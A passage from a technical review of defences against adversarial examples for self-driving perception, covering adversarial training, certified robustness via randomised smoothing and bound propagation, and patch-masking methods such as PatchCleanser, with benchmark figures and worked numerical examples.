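The next step needs new attacks, because the weights have changed and the old adversarial images may no longer fool the network.

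A linear model with two inputs shows the effect on the weights. In one training image of a pedestrian, the first input is a strong cue with a value of 1.0 and the second is a faint cue with a value of 0.02. The weights are 1 and 10, so the score is 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. A positive score means "pedestrian". An attacker with a budget of 0.03 per input lowers the inputs to 0.97 and −0.01, which reduces the score to 0.87.

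With a logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, an ordinary training step would raise the two weights to 1.23 and 10.005. The adversarial step raises the first to 1.29 but lowers the second to 9.997, because the attacker has turned the faint cue into evidence against a pedestrian. Over many steps, the model learns to rely on cues that are too strong for the attacker to reverse.

### The cost of training

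Ten-step PGD needs ten forward and backward passes, and the weight update needs one more, so a training step takes about eleven passes where ordinary training takes one. The real ratio is lower because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights. If that saves a third of each attack pass, the total is 10 × 2/3 + 1 ≈ 7.7 ordinary passes.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary iteration. Their loss also uses the unaltered image, which would account for roughly one extra pass. At that ratio, a two-day training run would take 18 days.

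Single-step attacks take much less compute, but training on them can fail abruptly, when the network becomes robust to that one step but stays vulnerable to attacks that take several. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared single-step and multi-step training on small CIFAR-100 networks under AutoAttack. At the smallest of four perturbation budgets, a single-step method kept 22.7% accuracy and ten-step training kept 23.8%. At the largest, they kept 0% and 4.1%, respectively.

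### Why it has survived adaptive attacks

Attackers defeat filters and purifiers by computing a gradient through or around them. Adversarial training adds no processing step that an attacker could bypass. The model's gradient normally stays usable, so a PGD test finds real weaknesses instead of getting stuck. Training has also already lowered the loss at the points PGD tends to find.

The RobustBench leaderboard lists the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its original figure was 45.8%, so years of better attacks have lowered it by less than two percentage points. Four other published defences on the leaderboard have less than 2% accuracy under attack.

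Adversarial training can still hide gradients if the developers choose poor settings. A popular variant called TRADES minimises

loss on the clean image + β × (difference between the predictions for the clean and altered images),

where a larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work showing that TRADES masks gradients under some settings. An adversarially trained model therefore needs the same adaptive testing as any other defence.

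### The leading scores

The table combines leaderboard results with one higher published score for ImageNet. The robust figure is the lowest known accuracy if RobustBench lists one, and otherwise the AutoAttack result. The first two rows are for historical comparison.

| Test and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
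| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Developers add the MeanSparse operator to a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its internal signals. It raised one CIFAR-10 network's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA reduced the score to 73.10%. An earlier CIFAR-10 version raised the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the BPDA attack reduced it to 68.94%. RobustBench shows a similar reversal on CIFAR-100. In all three cases, the network was slightly less robust with MeanSparse than without it. MeanSparse's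 L2 and ImageNet scores come from AutoAttack alone, so they are probably a little high.

The two ImageNet MeanSparse figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much accuracy 186 robust models lose in exchange for robustness. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The leaderboard also omits some strong results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvXL and reports an AutoAttack score almost nine points above that of the listed ImageNet leader.

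The scores for the two datasets aren't directly comparable, because the ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget. Even at the CIFAR-10 budget, the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked images. Accuracy would fall further at larger budgets. With ten-step training, the small CIFAR-10 networks in the single-step comparison above dropped from 47.0% at the smallest budget to 11.5% at the largest.

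### Whether the loss of clean accuracy is inherent

Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody has published a score for an ordinary model with the same one. Every ImageNet comparison uses two models with the same architecture, but the ordinary models were trained with their original recipes, so newer recipes might widen the gap.

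Some researchers believe that no training method can avoid such a loss, and Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and others that reaches this conclusion. In a made-up example of how it could happen, one visible feature identifies pedestrians correctly 90% of the time, and an attacker can't change it. There are also 100 faint features, each averaging +0.2 for a pedestrian and −0.2 otherwise, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. The average of these 100 features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time.

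An attacker who can shift each faint feature by 0.4 moves their average from +0.2 to −0.2, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. A robust model has to ignore these features, so its accuracy is limited to 90%. More training data wouldn't help, since the faint features do predict the class and the attacker can reverse them.

The dispute is about whether photographs are like this. If people recognise objects accurately without using faint features, then a classifier can, at least in principle, be both accurate and robust. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people agreed with the original label on about 90% of images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. The researchers say the attack had changed the other 10% so much that the label no longer fitted. This supports the optimistic view, but the 90% isn't directly comparable to a network's robust accuracy, because the attack was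 computed against a network and nobody can run white-box PGD on a person.

Results on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard also favour the view that data and model size matter. One training method appears there twice:

- Without extra data, a WideResNet-34-10 has 85.31% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy.
- With 20 million synthetic images, a shallower WideResNet-28-10 has 92.16% clean and 67.73% robust accuracy.

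Increasing model size had a similar effect in another group of entries, which all used 100 million synthetic images. Clean accuracy rose from 87.35% with the smallest network to 88.74% with the largest, and robust accuracy rose from 58.50% to 66.10%. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that more training samples reduced both clean and robust error, in theory and in experiments on three small image datasets.

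Once the data and the model are fixed, developers face a trade-off between robust accuracy and clean accuracy. In one of Wang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, using three attack steps instead of one in the final stage of training raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

On CIFAR-10, much of the loss in clean accuracy seems to come from limited data and small models. With 10 million synthetic images, one robust WideResNet-28-10 reaches 93.69% clean accuracy, 1.1 points below the same architecture with ordinary training and no synthetic images. It is still unclear whether a small loss is unavoidable, or whether the same remedy works for harder tasks. A driving company would also have to obtain the extra data.

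### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic CIFAR-10 datasets of different sizes and quality. For perfect synthetic data, their formula for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. With lower-quality images, E and B take different values.

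The fits also show that, with good synthetic images, ten times the computing power is best used to train a network about 3.6 times as large on a dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the worst images, the network should be 5.4 times as large and the dataset 1.9 times as large, because additional bad images help less.

The study's best network trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the original CIFAR-10 training set, and used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors. This extrapolates a billionfold beyond the largest experiment, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the estimate is good evidence that enlarging current methods won't be enough.

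Wang and colleagues scaled adversarial training furthest on ImageNet, using a model with a billion parameters and more than a billion web images. To make this feasible, their method, AdvXL, trains on small images with a weak attack for most of the run, then finishes with a short stage of larger images and a stronger attack. In a test with a smaller network, starting at 112 × 112 pixels instead of 224 × 224 cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final stage, robust accuracy was 39.3%.

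*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested a wider range of models against disturbances such as random changes, masks, image corruptions and changes of style. The average attack success rate was about 13.4 percentage points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, an abstract of the same work, reports a reduction of only 3.2 points for ten times as much training data. It also reports that some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images. These disturbances are closer to bad driving conditions than to a determined attacker, so the figures are of little use for judging white-box robustness.

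### Attacks that were not in the training

Training a model on attacks can leave it robust only to those attacks. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns of this overfitting and recommends testing with several attacks.

Robustness carries over between some budgets. AdvXL trained only on L-infinity changes, yet its largest model kept 70.4% accuracy against changes with an L2 norm of up to 2, and 46.7% against changes with an L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) of up to 75. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small changes to a network's architecture, especially to the layers that first process the image, improved robustness to the attack used in training, and even more so to other types of attack.

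These tests cover only small changes. A sticker over 1% of a 224 × 224 image covers about 500 pixels, or 1,500 colour values. It can change each value by up to 1.0, which gives an L2 norm of up to 39, whereas the L2 test allowed 2. Good results on all three norms therefore don't show that a model can withstand an adversarial patch, and defending against patches needs separate training and tests.

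Adversarial training is also weak against changes in colour and lighting. In the 2025 scaling study, training a network further on adversarial examples helped it handle changes in structure but not in colour distribution. A model trained only on faint pixel changes may therefore have little resistance to a roadside attacker who projects coloured light.

### From classifiers to detectors and driving models

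In all the leaderboard tasks, the model assigns one label to each photograph. A detector's loss combines errors in class, position and confidence over thousands of candidate boxes, so developers must choose which errors the training attack should cause. Suppose a detector scores 8,000 candidate positions in a frame with five real objects. An attack on the total loss may increase it most by creating false boxes in the other positions, and the detector would then get little training against attacks that hide real objects. Developers can avoid this by training on hiding and appearing attacks separately and reporting a result for each.

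For LiDAR, a perturbation budget might limit how far an attacker can move each measured point. Training on shifts of a few centimetres wouldn't prepare a detector for an attacker who adds a cluster of false points or removes the points from a real car. The inner maximisation should search over the physical changes in the threat model, including the number and position of added and missing points. Each type of change requires its own search, which adds to the computation.

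A model that outputs a distance or steering angle needs limits on error in both directions. For example, Chen and colleagues retrained a distance model on attacks. The retrained model performed fairly well against those attacks but badly underestimated long distances under random noise.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed 115 defence papers, 33 of which deal specifically with autonomous systems. But they note that most benchmarks are tailored to standard image tasks, which makes it difficult to compare results or transfer them to a vehicle. Recent research on training methods also often uses small images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports its main results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

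High resolution is a large part of why adversarial training takes so much computation for driving. A camera frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels has 41 times as many pixels as a 224 × 224 ImageNet image and 2,025 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. In a convolutional network, the computation per pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. If adversarial training takes nine times the computation of ordinary training, then training on one such frame takes about as much as 370 ordinary training passes on ImageNet-size images.

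Starting with small images, as AdvXL does, could reduce the computation needed for training, but it suits photographs in which the object fills much of the picture. Halving a frame's width and height shrinks a sign 15 pixels wide at 50 metres to between 7 and 8 pixels. A driving team that tries this should check whether the final stage at full resolution restores clean and robust detection of distant objects.

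Average scores can also hide failures on the classes that matter most for safety. CIFAR-10 includes cars and trucks but no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Even if pedestrians were one of its ten classes, an overall robust accuracy of 73.7% could mean 77% on the other nine and 44% on pedestrians. Developers of driving systems should report robust detection separately for each safety-relevant class, at several distances and at the camera's own resolution. They should also report the number of false detections on ordinary drives, include attacks not used in training, and compare every figure with that of an ordinary model that has the same architecture and training data.

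## Proving a bound on small changes

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's answer for one particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists, so it gives a lower bound. If a model has 50% certified accuracy and 70% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. A stronger attack within that budget could lower the 70% figure, but not below 50%.

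The proof shows that the model's answer is stable, but that answer can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different class, and that an adversarial example can have a certificate too. If an attacker has already altered a stop sign so that the model classifies it as a speed limit sign, the model may certify that wrong answer. Their extreme case is a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same class a 75% probability. It can certify every image but is useless. Developers avoid this problem on a test set because they know the correct labels, but those labels aren't available on the road.

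A certificate computed on the road still has some value if the attacker's change stays within the assumed limit. Suppose the change has an L2 norm of at most 0.5, and the model's answer on the altered image is certified out to an L2 distance of 1. The original image then lies inside the certified region, so the model would have given the same answer without the attack.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible bound for randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise. The procedure is:

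1. Copy the image many times and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy with an ordinary network.
3. Take the class with the most votes as the answer.
4. From the vote, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy this class.
5. If p is above one half, certify the L2 radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

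Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. It is 0.64 with p = 0.9 and 1.55 with p = 0.999. If the developer also has an upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up class, the formula becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to the simpler version when q = 1 − p.

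The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. A change δ moves the whole cloud by ‖δ‖. The developer knows only that at least a share p of the cloud falls in the region of the winning class, so the proof assumes the worst region consistent with that. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the change, the winning class still receives at least this share of the votes:

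Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A change with an L2 norm of 0.8 moves the centre 1.6 standard deviations closer to the boundary, and at least 77% of the copies still get the original class. The guaranteed share falls to 50% only when the norm reaches 1.16.

The argument holds for any network architecture, which is the method's main attraction. The bound is also tight in one sense, because a network with exactly that flat boundary would change its answer just beyond R. Proving a larger radius would therefore require knowing more about the network than the vote reveals.

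The network has to classify noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. The table shows their ImageNet results at each radius, using the noise level that worked best.

| L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

These figures date from 2019, but the trade-off comes from the formula. A larger radius needs more noise, which hides more of the picture. In a driving system, this would affect distant objects first. In the earlier sign example, the stroke of a digit is one pixel wide at 50 metres and differs from its background by 140 brightness levels, or 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is almost as large as that difference.

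### What a radius of 1.16 covers

An attacker who changes all three colour values of every pixel in a 20 × 20 patch by 0.5 changes 1,200 values. The L2 norm of this change is √(1,200 × 0.5²) = 17.3, about 15 times the certified radius. The certificate covers such a change to one pixel (norm 0.87) but not to two (1.22). To certify the whole patch with p = 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of 7.4, more than seven times the full range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything through it. Patches therefore need a different kind of certificate, based on masking parts of the image.

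Faint changes spread over the whole image can also fall outside the radius. If an attacker may change each of d values by up to ε, the L2 norm of the change can reach ε√d. On a CIFAR-10 image, the usual budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of 1.74, which exceeds the radius of 1.16. By the same formula, a radius of 1.16 guarantees protection only against changes of up to 0.76 brightness levels per value on a 224 × 224 colour image, and 0.12 levels on a 1,920 × 1,080 camera frame. Cullen and colleagues prove this conversion in general form and warn that a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the certificate's can create unfounded confidence.

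Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that larger images tolerate more noise. Doubling an image's width and height lets a network average over four times as many pixels for each detail, so σ and the radius can both roughly double. This helps against a change with a fixed L2 norm, but not against a sticker, which also covers four times as many pixels in the larger image and so has twice the L2 norm.

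Movement is even harder to certify. If the edge of the lane marking in the earlier example is 100 pixels long, shifting that edge sideways by one pixel changes the image by an L2 norm of 9.5, eight times the certified radius.

### The cost of the vote

Each vote requires a full pass through the network. At 10 milliseconds a pass, 1,000 votes run one after another take 10 seconds. The votes are independent, so they can run in parallel, but finishing them within one frame at 30 frames a second would take more than 300 processors of that speed.

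Fewer votes give a smaller certified radius, because p is estimated from the votes. At 99.9% confidence, if all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, the largest radius the system can certify is then 0.75 from 100 votes, 1.23 from 1,000 and 1.91 from 100,000, however robust the network is. With 1,000 votes, the system can certify the radius of 1.16 only if at most one copy disagrees.

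Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 votes per certificate, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 votes. At that setting, the system classified 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12% because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 votes and 1% with 10,000.

A vehicle would probably run the version that needs less computation and leave certification to the test laboratory. Its behaviour could then differ from what the developers proved. Within the certified radius, an attacker can't make another class the true winner, but can reduce the winner's share to just over half. A vote of 100 copies can't separate 51% from 49%, so the system abstains. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear margin. Leaving the planner without an answer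 about a stop sign for two seconds may be as dangerous as giving it a wrong one.

The 99.9% confidence also applies to each image separately. A system that certified every frame at 30 frames a second would process 108,000 frames an hour, and up to 108 of those certificates could be wrong on average.

### Bounds without a vote

Some methods analyse the network itself and give a proof with no statistical error. The most direct methods, called exact methods, search every case in which a change could alter the answer. Each unit that might be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 20 such units give about a million. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that this growth led researchers to look for bounds that take less computation. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not worked by 2019 on networks with more than about 100,000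 units.

Bound propagation calculates ranges instead of searching. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for any other, the answer is certified.

The ranges can be much too wide. For example, with a budget of 0.1, an input of 0.5 can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and an input of 0.2 between 0.1 and 0.3. One unit computes their difference, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and another computes their sum, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. The score is the sum minus the difference minus 0.1, and a positive score means "pedestrian". Interval arithmetic combines the smallest sum with the largest difference and gets a minimum score of 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, so it can't certify the answer. But the smallest sum and the largest difference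 require different values of the first input, so they can't occur together. The score simplifies to twice the second input minus 0.1, which is always at least 0.1.

Methods based on linear relaxation avoid this mistake by recording how each unit depends on the inputs. Cullen and colleagues describe them as usually tighter but less general than plain intervals. Both approaches require adding a term to the training loss that rewards narrow ranges, and both restrict which architectures developers can use. Both also need too much time and memory to be practical for complex networks or high-dimensional inputs, and most of a driving system's perception involves such networks or inputs.

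Lipschitz-constrained networks limit how much the output can change for a given change to the input. Suppose no class score can change by more than the L2 norm of the change to the image, and the top score leads the next by 0.8. Any change below 0.4 then leaves the top class in place, because its score falls by less than 0.4 and every other score rises by less than 0.4. Checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network. However, such networks are hard to build. A bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers, so ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, and a lead of 0.8 then certifies only changes below about 0.0004. Designers therefore have to keep each layer's bound near 1, which limits what the network can learn. Cullen and colleagues report that these methods can be ten times faster than randomised smoothing but support fewer architectures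 and often certify smaller distances.

No common ranking of certified accuracy covers all these methods. The verification contest VNN-COMP compares success rates and running times on shared code, but Cullen and colleagues note that it covers only bound propagation and related methods. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a relaxation method on the same small network. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and its lead grew when it used a larger network that the other method couldn't handle. The comparison slightly favours smoothing, because smoothing's certificates hold with 99.9% confidence while the other method's hold with certainty. It is also seven years old, so it is poor evidence about today's bound-propagation or Lipschitz networks.

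### Certifying a detector's boxes

A detector returns positions as well as classes, and the mean is a poor way to combine positions. If the detector places the left edge of a car at pixel 400 in 99 noisy copies of an image and at pixel 1,400 in one, the mean is 410 but the median is 400. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore certified the median in *Detection as Regression*.

Their bound follows from the same moving cloud of noisy images. They used noise with σ = 0.25 and an attack budget of 0.36, so an attack can move the cloud by at most 1.44 standard deviations. The median edge position after the attack must then lie between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the edge positions before it. If those percentiles are pixels 396 and 405, an attack within the budget can't move the certified edge outside that range.

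The software removes most of the noise from each copy with a denoising network and then runs the detector. It groups the boxes by class and location so that it compares the same car across copies. Finally, it takes the median and the two outer percentiles of each edge's position. A box counts as certified if its class can't change and its worst possible position still overlaps the true box by at least 50%. For a box 100 pixels square that matches the true one exactly, each edge may move inwards by up to 14 pixels. Hiding attacks are especially hard to rule out because a copy in which the detector misses the object counts as an infinite position, so an object that disappears in more than 7.5% of the copies can't be certified.

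Chiang and colleagues tested the method with YOLOv3 on 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Smoothing reduced the detector's average precision on unaltered images from 48.7% to about 32%, and its certified precision was about 4.2%. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN started with higher scores, but their certified precision was below 2%. The budget of 0.36 is roughly equivalent to changing each of a single pixel's three colour values by 53 brightness levels. Each image took 2,000 passes. Chiang and colleagues say the certified precision is far below what real applications need.

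The detector may be more robust than the 4.2% bound implies. An attack within the budget lowered its recall, the share of real objects it found, by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably loose. That is plausible, but their attack took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies. A stronger attack might have found more failures, so the detector's true robustness could be far from either figure.

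### Counting changed points and pixels

An L2 limit makes little sense for a LiDAR attacker who can place a false point anywhere. A limit on the number of altered points fits better, and certificates for such limits use random samples of the points instead of added noise. Suppose a cloud contains 1,000 points, the attacker alters 20 of them, and each vote uses 20 points chosen at random. About two thirds of the votes use no altered points. At worst, the attacker switches the other third from the winning class to the runner-up. If the vote before the attack was 90% to 5%, the winner still leads by 57% to 38%.

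PointGuard applies this kind of sampling to point clouds, and a later method, PointCert, gives guarantees without statistical error. Both classify a point cloud as a single object, so neither finds the cars in a street scene. Sampling also leaves few points on distant objects. A pedestrian represented by 50 points would contribute one point, on average, to a 2% sample.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to models that combine several kinds of input. It samples each input separately, so it can certify one limit for the camera and another for the depth sensor. The older method used for comparison pools the elements of all the inputs before sampling. On a task that recognises emotions from video and sound, MMCert guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of test samples when an attacker could modify eight video frames and eight audio frames, while the older method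 guaranteed none. With ten of each, MMCert's figure also fell to zero, although it stayed above 40% if the attacker could only add frames and above 60% if the attacker could only delete them.

The driving task was road segmentation on the KITTI benchmark, using a colour image and a depth image of 375 × 1,242 pixels each. On 58 test images, MMCert outperformed the older method for every combination of limits tested. However, its settings limited what it could prove. Each vote used 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels, about 1.9% and 0.2% of the totals. For a certificate, the winner's lead must be at least twice the share of votes that used an altered pixel, so at least half the votes must have used none. With equal limits for the two images, that allows only about 30 altered pixels in each, even if the vote is unanimous, which is fewer than the 36 in a patch 6 pixels square.

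Smaller samples would raise the maximum number of changes the proof can cover, but they would also give the network less information. MMCert also recommends taking fewer elements from whichever sensor is easier to attack, which helped when the attacker could change more depth pixels than colour pixels. This requires deciding in advance which sensor is easier to attack, and the attacker may target the other one.

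### Whether certificates are the most promising route for driving

In *Certified Robustness in Automated Driving Perception*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared certified methods for images and point clouds by clean accuracy, certified accuracy and computation. They call certified robustness one of the most promising defences. They conclude that certified fusion models may withstand attacks on several sensors with certified accuracy above 60%, and that randomised smoothing can scale to large datasets while losing no more than 12% of clean accuracy. Yan and Yin also name adversarial training and randomised smoothing as the two promising directions, but both worked on the review, so this isn't independent support.

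The figures depend heavily on the task and the budget. MMCert's result on emotion recognition fell from more than 40% to zero when the attacker's budget grew by two frames of each kind, so a certified accuracy above 60% is informative only alongside the attack limits it assumes. Detection can also lose more than 12%. YOLOv3 lost about 17 percentage points, a third of its precision, for a budget that covers a moderate change to one pixel. The review does identify the main practical obstacle, which is the number of samples that smoothing needs, and recommends that future research reduce it.

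Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security, because people hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other protection. They also warn that a published radius helps attackers by showing them where not to search, so only trusted users should see it. Their criticism of the small budgets is well founded, but they support their prediction of complacency with no study of users who relied on certificates.

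*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends research on certifying robustness under ℓp norms, the family that includes L2 and L-infinity. It treats resistance to small, norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and argues that certification has practical value that testing with attacks can't provide. The two positions are closer than they look, because failing under a tiny change is a real weakness even though passing doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand a sticker on a sign.

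For the roadside attackers in a typical threat model, the evidence doesn't yet support choosing certificates over adversarial training. Adversarial training needs no extra network passes at run time and keeps much more accuracy under attack, though that accuracy isn't proven. Certificates make more sense against an attacker inside the image stream who must keep changes tiny to avoid other checks, and for small classifiers that don't have to run on every frame. Certificates that hold for up to a set number of false LiDAR points are the most interesting for driving, because they cover something physical attackers do. They still need to work on whole scenes and with far more than 30 changes.

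A buyer whose supplier offers a certificate should ask for its norm and radius, then translate the radius into a number of pixels, points or brightness levels. The supplier should also state how many votes the vehicle uses in traffic, how often it abstains, and what the planner does when it gets no answer. The software also needs checking, because a proof about exact numbers may not hold for a program that rounds them. Cullen and colleagues point to privacy software, where researchers found attacks that exploit floating-point arithmetic despite the mathematical guarantees.

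## Finding and masking adversarial patches

Certificates for small changes rarely cover stickers, but an adversarial patch is vulnerable because it leaves every pixel outside it unaltered. If a defender covers the whole patch, the attacker has no influence left, and an ordinary network can work with the rest of the image. Masking can't remove a faint change spread over the whole image, because no part of the image is clean.

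Masking a patch is difficult because the defender doesn't know where it is. The patch may not even touch the object it hides, because detectors also use an object's surroundings as evidence. Some defences search for the patch and remove it. Others cover each place where a patch could be, one after another, and combine the model's outputs in a way that allows a proof of robustness.

### Locating a patch and removing it

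Early defences looked for fixed signs of a patch, such as unusually sharp local detail. Adaptive attacks later defeated two of them, as Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) note in *PatchCleanser*. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a network to find patches instead. Their defence has three steps:

1. A segmentation network marks each pixel as patch or not patch.
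2. A completion algorithm extends the marked area to cover the full patch.
3. The software blanks out that area and runs an ordinary detector on the result.

They trained the segmentation network first on 55,000 attacked images, then on patches designed to escape it. For COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, the second stage took about eight hours on ten GPUs. Adversarial training of the detector itself took 32 hours for each of ten passes through the data.

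The completion step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the patch has one of the shapes and sizes on the defender's list and the network's errors in marking it stay within a set limit. Suppose the patch is a square of 100 × 100 pixels and the limit is 10% of its area, or 1,000 pixels. The algorithm compares the marked area with every possible 100 × 100 square and covers each square that differs from it by 1,000 pixels or fewer. If the network missed 800 pixels of the real patch and made no other mistakes, the real patch is one of those squares, so the final mask covers it. If an attacker makes the network miss 1,500 pixels, the guarantee no longer holds. Nobody can check on the road whether the errors are within the limit, because that would require knowing where the patch is.

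Against patches of 100 × 100 pixels on COCO, the defence raised the detector's average precision from 14.4% to 45.0%, and the score on unaltered images stayed at 49.0%. Liu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on the segmentation network and the detector together, and report that their defence remained more robust than the alternatives. A buyer should ask for the score under this attack. On photographs of real printed patches, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, but this is a weak test because the attack failed 92% of the time even without a defence.

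Because this method changes only the image, it could also run in front of an end-to-end driving model. Many detection methods can't, because they need intermediate results such as boxes or class scores, which end-to-end systems don't supply (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, *AD²*, 2026).

### Limiting how much a patch can reach

A proof of robustness has to hold even when no part of the system recognises the patch. PatchGuard, an earlier method from the same research group as PatchCleanser, achieves this by restricting each of the network's internal features to a small window of the image, so a patch can corrupt only the features whose windows it touches. The final step combines the features in a way that limits the influence of any small cluster of them.

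Suppose each window is 17 pixels wide and a new one starts every 8 pixels across a 224 × 224 image. That gives 26 × 26 = 676 windows. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch six windows in each direction, or 36 in total, about 5%. In a network where each feature depends on the whole image, the same patch could corrupt every feature.

The restriction also keeps the network from processing whole objects at once. On ImageNet, PatchGuard had a clean accuracy of about 55%, while ordinary networks of the time reached 80 to 90%. PatchGuard's low clean accuracy also limits its certified accuracy, which can't be higher.

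### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser leaves the network alone and changes the image. The defender first estimates the largest patch an attacker could use, then chooses a set of masks such that at least one of them covers the patch wherever it lies. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the spacing s and mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up, and m = p + s − 1.

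With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers 33 to 96. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at 63, so it fits under the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 fits under the second. Six positions in each direction make 36 masks.

Classification then takes up to two rounds:

1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
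2. Otherwise, note the majority answer and every mask that produced a different one. Keep each of these dissenting masks in place in turn, and add each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all 36 results agree with the dissenting answer, return it. If they don't, discard it.
3. If no dissenting answer survives, return the majority answer.

Suppose a sticker makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The network outputs "stop" under the one mask that covers the sticker and "speed limit" under the other 35. With the sticker covered, adding a second mask doesn't change the output, so the system returns "stop". An attacker might try to fool the system by making one of the other masks produce "give way". But that mask leaves at least part of the sticker visible, and when a second mask covers the sticker, the output changes to "stop". Because the two outputs differ, the system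 discards "give way".

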